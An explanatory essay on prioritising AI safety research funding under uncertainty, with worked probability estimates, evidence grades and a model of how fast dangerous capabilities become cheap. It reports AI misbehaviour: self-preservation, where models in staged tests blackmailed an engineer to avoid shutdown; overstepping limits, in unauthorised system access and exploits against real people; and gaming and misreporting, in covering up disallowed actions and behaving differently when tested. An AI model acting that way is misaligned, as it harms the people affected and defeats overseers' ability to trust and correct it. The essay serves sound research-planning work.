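# Advising on AI safety research priorities when it is unknown whether the methods will work

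## What a safety research adviser has to decide, and what is unknown

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It produces methods for training a system, inspecting it or limiting its misuse. An adviser on research priorities helps philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments choose which research to pay for. They have to choose before anyone knows which methods will succeed, or whether the successful ones will arrive in time.

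Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give, and three teams each ask for $5 million over three years. One team hopes to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within certain limits. Another wants to examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deceiving the people who run it. The third would remove dangerous biology from the text that models learn from. No team can show that its method works on the systems that will matter. Each method also has a deadline, the date when the danger it addresses arrives, and nobody knows when that is.

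The foundation is hypothetical, but its terms are ordinary. Schmidt Sciences, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), offered grants of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. A three-year grant that starts now would end in December 2029. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. A three-year grant could therefore take up all the time left before powerful AI is built.

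As of December 2026, AI models are already very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced of them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but Lindsey (2026), writing on the record for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and have tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. Alignment, which means making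 an AI system behave as its developers intend, works well enough for everyday use but still fails in important ways.

### The main families of method

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and surveys most of what a funder is likely to see.

Developers rely first on training models to behave as intended. They reward a model for good answers, train it on written statements of the values it should follow, and choose its training data. Interpretability researchers inspect a model's internals for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as deception, so that an overseer does not have to rely only on the model's answers.

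Other researchers test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would allow an AI system to cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or its own actions. These tests don't make a model safer, but a developer can learn from them that it needs stronger safeguards. Filters and monitors operate outside a finished model, blocking harmful requests and tracking what the model does. In a branch of this work called AI control, researchers design the monitoring on the assumption that the model may be trying to evade it.

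Theoretical work aims at guarantees, such as a numerical bound on how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Engineers have such assurances for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but according to the Singapore Consensus, nobody can yet give them for the behaviour of the strongest AI systems.

These families rest on different assumptions about the world, and an adviser should have each applicant state theirs. Arb Research's yearly review of technical safety work lists the assumptions behind each agenda. Ordinary training works if, among many other conditions, capabilities grow smoothly and models find it hard to deceive their trainers at the first attempt. AI control instead starts from the case where the model is already working against its overseers. Two applicants may therefore disagree far more about what AI systems will be like than about technique. A funder unsure which of them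 is right can support both, which is one reason to judge a portfolio (all the research efforts supported at once) as a whole rather than grant by grant. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus agreed widely on what needs research but did not all agree on how to rank it, so an adviser can't take an order of priority from their list.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way of regaining it. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Misalignment is the most discussed route to loss of control, though people could also hand over control gradually without any system seizing it.

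A method can work perfectly against one danger and do nothing about the other. If the interpretability team succeeds, a developer can tell whenever a model is deceiving someone. But if a terrorist asks the model for help with a pathogen and the model helps, it has deceived nobody, so the detector does not flag it. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is, if anything, more useful to the terrorist. The biology team has the reverse problem. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot teach anyone else, but it may still know enough about computers to copy itself out of its developer's servers.

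Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says misuse depends on safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and a developer's willingness to hold it back.

The deadlines also differ. Loss of control could begin inside a company, with a model that nobody outside has seen, so a method against it has to be ready before the developer starts using the model. Widespread misuse requires many people to have the capability. They get it partly because costs fall and partly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot control how people use a downloaded model, and a filter on the developer's own servers doesn't help because users can run the model without it. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight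 models 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones. That lag roughly indicates the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at a leading developer and when it becomes widely available, during which people can build defences. The buffer helps the biology team less than it might hope, because the team's filter has to be applied before an open-weight developer starts training.

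Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Monitoring can catch a malicious user or a misbehaving model, and Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own parameters. But an adviser who forgets the distinction can leave one danger only partly covered. Arb Research's review, for instance, includes the filtering of training data but deliberately excludes misuse, security and society's resilience to attack. A foundation that treated the review as complete would find the biology team there, but could miss the screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which Casper and Mindermann list among the priorities for biological security.

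### Four things nobody knows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. For research funding, the missing evidence is about readiness, meaning whether a method works on the systems that matter, at a cost developers will pay, by the date it is needed. It helps to split this question into four.

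A method may not work at all, and research teams sometimes give up on agendas that once looked promising. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure progress. Apparent success can also mislead, because some models now detect tests and behave differently during them.

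A method that works today may fail on stronger systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise fixes for ten kinds of failure, and the best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is somewhat encouraging, but public benchmarks can measure those failures, and the worry about stronger systems is mostly about behaviour that people can no longer check. Reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, which developers do now, is already becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its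 reasoning down.

An adviser must also consider time. A problem's difficulty, meaning the total research effort needed to solve it, is known only once it is solved. Shah and colleagues note that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready when developers need them, so they favour mitigations that a developer could add to present training at short notice. Lindsey's team has similarly moved towards work likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. How much time is enough remains in dispute. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing capability progress so that risk prevention can keep up. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two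 from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

Finally, developers might not use a method even when it is ready. This is the unknown that technical people most easily neglect, though there is good evidence for it. The Singapore Consensus reports that researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not been enough to get developers to adopt the remedies.

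A method is ready only if all four go well, so the chances multiply:

P(ready) = P(works) × P(carries over, if it works) × P(in time, if it carries over) × P(used, if it is in time)

Here is the calculation for the foundation's three applicants. The inputs are invented.

| Proposal | Works | Carries over | In time | Used | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% |
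| Reading internals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Filtering biology from training data | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15% |

On these numbers, the biology team looks strong in every scientific column but reaches only 15% overall, because few developers would adopt its filter. Perfect science would raise that figure only to 30%. Doubling the chance of adoption, from 0.3 to 0.6, would also raise it to 30%, and might cost far less than $5 million. Adoption matters much less for the theorists, who need to get a result, and to get it sooner.

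Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps has an obvious weakness, because the result can depend on how many steps the adviser divides the question into. An adviser who is unsure tends to put each probability near one half, which gives about 6% for four steps and 0.4% for eight, even though the research is the same. The product is best used for finding the step least likely to succeed, and an adviser should check it against a direct guess at the overall probability.

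The adviser also needs more than the chance that the tools will be ready in time to decide on the grant. The decision depends heavily on safety productivity, which is how much a unit of safety research lowers the risk from later systems, and on the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The interpretability team's tools might help engineers find out why a model fails and so make it more capable. That would be a spillover, an effect of safety research on the speed at which AI becomes more capable, and it would bring the deadline nearer. It would also blur the line between safety work and capability research, which makes AI systems more capable whatever its effect on safety.

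The foundation could also fund one team now and hold back $5 million until the first results come in. Whether it should do so depends on the value of information, which is how much better it expects its decision to be if it learns something first. Whatever it chooses, it risks regret, a technical term for the difference between what its choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, given how the world turns out to be.

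### Who takes the advice, and what they can change

A philanthropic funder can change which questions outside researchers work on. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, describes how one such funder does this: writing up possible areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, interviewing experts, pitching neglected work to researchers and sifting proposals. The funder cannot alter a training run. Its grantees will often have to test their ideas on weaker models than the ones that worry people, because companies keep the strongest to themselves, so it takes longer to learn whether the results carry over to those stronger models.

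AI companies control nearly everything the funder lacks, including the models, the computing power and the decision to release. They can even move the deadline, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced the delay.

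Governments also fund research. The Alignment Project, a coalition launched by the UK's AI Security Institute, has over £15 million to give in grants of up to £1 million, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Unlike foundations, governments can also require developers to use a method, but few seem equipped to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety, evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for matters such as controlling deployment or reporting incidents.

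Individual researchers also take advice about what to learn and which team to join. Each decides only how to spend a few years of their own work, but everyone else's plans depend on researchers agreeing to carry them out. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If the foundation wants a fourth proposal that nobody has submitted, it will have to find someone who wants to do the work.

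## Judging whether a safety method works and when it could be ready

Suppose the foundation does find someone to write a fourth proposal. The new team would train models on the reasons for behaving well, and not only on examples of good behaviour, so that a model working unsupervised does not sabotage or deceive the people it works for. It asks for $5 million, like the others. After some reading and a few interviews, the adviser puts a 0.6 chance on the method working at all, 0.5 on its carrying over to stronger systems, 0.5 on its being ready by the deadline and 0.7 on developers using it. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well. The product is

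0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

or about 10%. The foundation will want to know where the four figures came from, and which of them to check before it pays.

### Setting the four figures

For the first figure, the adviser should look for a fair comparison with the cheapest alternative, since a method that performs worse than a simpler one does not justify spending $5 million. For the second, the adviser should look for results under conditions the team did not tune its method for, such as unfamiliar tasks, larger models or another developer's models. Adoption depends on what the method costs to run, whether it makes a model less useful, and whether any developer already uses something like it.

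Estimating whether a method will be ready in time takes more arithmetic, because both its completion date and the deadline are uncertain. The adviser can ask how likely the method is to be ready by each of several dates, then average those chances, weighting each by the chance that the deadline falls on that date.

| Deadline (end of year) | Chance of this deadline | Chance the method is ready by then |
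|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2028 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2029 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2030 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The weighted average is 0.5. An estimate of when a method will be ready has to include the time the developer needs to try it on a full-size model and fit it into training. Research teams tend to leave this time out.

A team's past speed may also be a poor guide to how soon its method could be ready. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise fixes for failures that public benchmarks measure, and the best fixes from AI agents beat theirs. For each attempt, the agents trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Research that can be scored automatically could therefore finish much sooner than past speed would suggest, while research that needs slow human judgement gains less. Faster AI progress would probably also bring the deadline nearer,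 so the adviser should not let the team assume both fast AI help and a distant deadline.

### Which figure to check first

Raising the lowest probabilities to 100% would increase the product most. If the adviser were certain that the method carries over, the product would double to 21%, while being certain of adoption would raise it only to 15%. But the adviser also needs a check that can be done before the grant decision and could change it.

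Say the foundation values each percentage point of readiness at $625,000, so that a $5 million grant breaks even at 8%. At 10.5% the grant looks worth making, with an expected surplus of about $1.6 million. The team could first run a pilot, training a small model and then auditing it in situations unlike the training. Suppose a method that works and carries over would pass the pilot 80% of the time, and any other method 30% of the time. The chance that it works and carries over starts at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and by Bayes' rule becomes

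after a pass: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.53

after a failure: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.11

If the pilot passes, the overall estimate rises to 19%. If it fails, the estimate drops to 4%, well below break-even, and the foundation keeps its money. The pilot has a 55% chance of failing, and a failure would spare the foundation an expected loss of about $2.6 million, so the foundation should be willing to pay up to about $1.4 million for the pilot.

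A round of interviews with developers, by contrast, might move the adoption figure to 0.8 or 0.6. The product would then be 12% or 9%, and the foundation would fund the team in both cases, so the interviews would not help with this decision. They might help a lot with the decision about the biology team, whose adoption figure was only 0.3. The timing figure is as low as the one for carrying over, but a few months of study would probably not shift it much, so carrying over is the thing to check.

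### Grades of evidence

Applicants will offer evidence of very different strength, and it helps to sort it by what it leaves open.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A result on a toy model, where researchers know the right answer because they built it in | The idea can work in principle | Whether real models resemble the toy |
| Success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a score | The method changes a measured behaviour in a real model | Whether the score tracks the danger, and whether something simpler does as well |
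| Success on held-out tests, which differ from anything the team tuned the method on | The effect reaches beyond the original test | Stronger models, and situations nobody thought of testing |
| The developer's own audit of a full-size model | The method survives full training at a cost the developer accepts | Whether the model recognised the audit, and whether the developer looked hard enough |
| An independent audit of a deployed model | People with less at stake searched for failures in the system that the public uses | Rare failures, and the next model |

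Chen and colleagues' fixes did well on a held-out benchmark, in audits spanning many turns of conversation, and on larger models. That is good evidence by the standards of the field, but it doesn't include tests on a deployed model. Many proposals will have only benchmark results to support them.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Research on sparse autoencoders is an example of a field relying on a convenient score. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, but for some time they judged progress largely by reconstruction, which is how accurately a few features could reproduce the original activity.

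In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different kind of test. They compared ways of detecting prompts whose author wants to do harm, a task that is useful whichever method is used. The prompts included some disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model past its safeguards. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They had predicted that the autoencoder would do better on the unfamiliar examples, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data.

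The prediction was wrong. On the unfamiliar examples, the linear probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks.

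One such result may not be enough reason for a funder to change direction. Smith and colleagues called theirs disheartening but changed direction only because other projects had found much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent advantage over simple methods, though it is not fully independent evidence because two of the Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. The paper's lead authors write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results misled them several times, and that the improvement vanished once they had tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare with.

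*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap between the score and usefulness with a later test on artificial data whose features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a team tracking only the variation would have thought the method was working well.

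Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team judged that progress would have been much faster with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction shows promise. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to look for unexpected things in a model, but it thinks the field invested too much in them. The evidence for linear probes is much better, so the adviser should ask which tool the foundation's interpretability team means to use.

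Richard Ngo objected, in a comment on the essay, that the most important breakthroughs rarely start with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton predicting how mechanics would change the world. The team conceded that he might be right and that some of the field should work that way, but thought curiosity-driven work was already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. A funder can allow for Ngo's point by reserving some money for open-ended work and agreeing in advance on a date to review the results. Stopping also need not be final, since an abandoned method can become worth trying again.

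### Training a model on the test, and training it on reasons

The fourth team's idea has a close precedent at Anthropic. In staged tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train out such behavior, measuring each by how often a model misbehaved across three staged tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

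Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Although that would count as a solved problem on a benchmark, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

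They then tried training data in which the model faces no dilemma itself but gives careful answers to users who ask for advice about ethical problems. Training on 3 million tokens of this data (tokens are the word fragments that models read) matched the best result on the tests, which had taken 85 million, and the model also did better on the separate audit. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

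This is encouraging for the fourth team and supports a first figure of at least 0.6. It is less certain that the methods will carry over to other models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A method that works at Anthropic may also depend on training that other companies' models have not had. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand.

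In December 2026 Lindsey gave a gloomier account from the same company, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. I don't think the two accounts contradict each other.

Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported what worked best, while Lindsey describes how such efforts usually turn out. The usual outcome is the better starting point for a proposal with no held-out results, and a figure of 0.5 for carrying over may be too high.

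Real use has exposed further failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, so an audit can find a fault well before anyone has a method that removes it.

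### Why safety scores are hard to read

Safety progress would be easier to judge if a better score on a safety benchmark reliably meant a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. It used the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks. Each model's capability score was its position on the single dimension along which the models differed most (the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variation). The paper then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

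| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long reading passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
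| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model and present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. The choice of formula can also matter, since one common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and another at 20.1%.

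A high correlation between safety scores and general ability across models does not prove that a particular method is useless. An applicant can address this concern by testing the same model before and after applying the method, and showing that its safety score rose while its general ability stayed the same. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good either.

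Their models date from 2024, and later work has found a different problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same ability rank models in much the same order, but that safety benchmarks with the same label often do not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations are frequently around zero or negative. The study does not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single trait. In either case, a good result on one refusal benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

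Benchmarks also have more ordinary weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with a model, although many worrying failures arise over long tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks in general, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes that benchmarks also go out of date quickly, because their questions leak into training data or models reach the top of the scale. An adviser can at least ask each applicant to report error bars and to use a second benchmark and a test that the team has not yet seen.

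Even a well-made test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Accepting the original score would have given them false reassurance. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like its blackmail tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike that training.

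### Judging a method before the systems it is meant for exist

Some researchers doubt that any of this evidence applies to the systems that matter most. Future models may be fundamentally different from current ones, and a method that works today can stop working. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a method that relies on reading it has already become less effective.

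A method's failure on today's models is usually more informative than its success. Suppose the adviser gives a method a 30% chance of working on future systems. A method that will work on them has a 90% chance of passing a test on today's models, and one that won't has a 60% chance, because today's models are easier. A pass then raises the estimate from 30% to only 39%, while a failure cuts it to about 10%. Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly that if sparse autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should make something new possible now.

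The argument depends on the 90% figure. Some methods need abilities that present models lack. For example, a plan to have trustworthy AI assistants check work too difficult for people could fail today because the assistants are too weak, and succeed later. If a method that will eventually work is just as likely to fail today as one that never will, the adviser learns nothing from the failure. Smith and colleagues also found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that more work would fix. The adviser should therefore have the team write down, before the test, what result it expects and what result would change its mind. If the team cannot name a result that would change its mind, the foundation has only the team's judgement to rely on.

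A benchmark is the wrong test for theoretical research. A proof about one system holds for a stronger one if the stronger system also meets its assumptions, so the adviser can ask whether any real model meets those assumptions now and whether the team can prove something useful about a small model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, responds to the broader doubt by arguing that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. It adds that anyone who disagrees should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work. By late 2026, the doubt is partly about access to the companies' unreleased models. The foundation could make the last part of a grant depend on a developer agreeing to try the method on one of those models.

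## Estimating when a dangerous capability becomes cheap

The fourth team's calculation assumed that the deadline was equally likely to fall at any point over four years. An adviser can make a better estimate for misuse, because misuse can't become widespread until many people can afford the capability, and there are records of how quickly AI costs have fallen.

Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion training its newest model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Few organisations can spend that much. The foundation wants to know how soon somebody could get the same ability for $1 million.

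### Why the same capability gets cheaper while the best model gets dearer

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations, which are the single arithmetic steps that chips perform, and operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

f_h stands for the price and quality of chips, and f_a for the quality of the algorithms. The operations per dollar from machine-learning chips have doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved every nine months the operations needed to recognise images with a given accuracy, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these cut the cost of the same performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

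Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

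Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. They follow Tucker and colleagues (2020), whose *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* made the same distinction for data. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed amount of money buys more performance, so the richest developers move further ahead. Those developers have also chosen to spend more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. People who say AI is getting cheaper and people who say it is getting more expensive can therefore both be right, since the first usually mean a fixed capability and the second the best model.

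So a new danger will usually appear first at a few large developers and reach everyone else later. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. If a specialised biological tool that took as little computation turned out to be dangerous, it would be cheap to build from the start. A large developer can also fail to notice what its model can do until the public is using it.

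### How many years the fall takes

If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs C today will cost C/g^t after t years. Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives

years until affordable = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a fall from $1 billion to $1 million, C/B is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.91. At threefold a year, the wait is 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years.

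| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 8.5 times | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The threefold rate is slightly slower than the older price records. The sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast algorithms are improving by putting models that took different tests onto one scale of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the framework then uses data on training compute to separate the improvement due to more operations from the improvement due to better software. The sixfold estimate is in operations, not dollars. If chips also keep improving by 1.4 times a year, the cost falls by a factor of about 8.5 a year.

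Developers keep their training costs secret, so the adviser's starting figure of $1 billion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would move the answer by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. The choice between the two rates matters more, since it moves the answer by 2.4 years.

### Which rate to use

Recent evidence from the leading companies favours the faster rates. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, so these much more capable models used at most five times as many. The commentator Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to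 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that the strongest Claude models could have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up further as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The formula assumes a constant g, so its dates will be too late if McCandlish is right.

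One reason to be more cautious is that leading companies no longer publish their best algorithms. Outsiders get them when staff change jobs, when somebody leaks them, or when another team has the same idea, so the rate inside Anthropic doesn't apply to a group with $1 million. Models from developers outside the leading companies are a better guide for that group, and Epoch AI's published data allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took 6.4 times fewer operations to train than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, and scored 133 on the index against GPT-4's 126. The operations needed therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. With cheaper chips included, the cost fell by a factor of about 4 a year, which would bring $1 billion down to $1 million in about five years. The true rate was probably higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model.

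The other reason is that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one design saves a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 operations but only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. As a capability gets cheaper, the runs that produce it get smaller, so the cost may fall more slowly later on. If it fell sixfold a year for the first half of the fall (measured in logarithms) and threefold a year for the second half, the wait would be 1.9 + 3.1 = 5 years.

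For a developer that has to train its own model, a reasonable estimate for a thousandfold fall in cost is roughly four to six years. Governments that plan to watch for dangerous training runs should expect those runs to need less compute over time. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

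### Ways to avoid the training cost

Most people who want a dangerous capability may be able to copy a model that has it instead of training one from scratch. In a technique called distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer pays for the answers and a smaller training run, but not for the experiments and mistakes that went into the stronger model. The stronger model's owner can look for suspicious patterns of use, but cannot block all questions without giving up the product.

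A group can also start from someone else's base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained further to solve problems and follow instructions. Anthropic's results suggest how much this later training can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A group that downloads a good base model could make similar gains without paying for pretraining, the most expensive stage.

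When a developer releases a finished model's parameters, the price of its capabilities drops to the cost of running it. Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer cannot reverse this. Theft could have the same effect, and they name competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those that might attempt it. A thief who publishes the parameters could end the adaptation buffer on the day the capability first appears.

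The capability becomes cheap when the first of these routes opens:

date it becomes cheap = the earliest of (training from scratch, copying, open release, theft)

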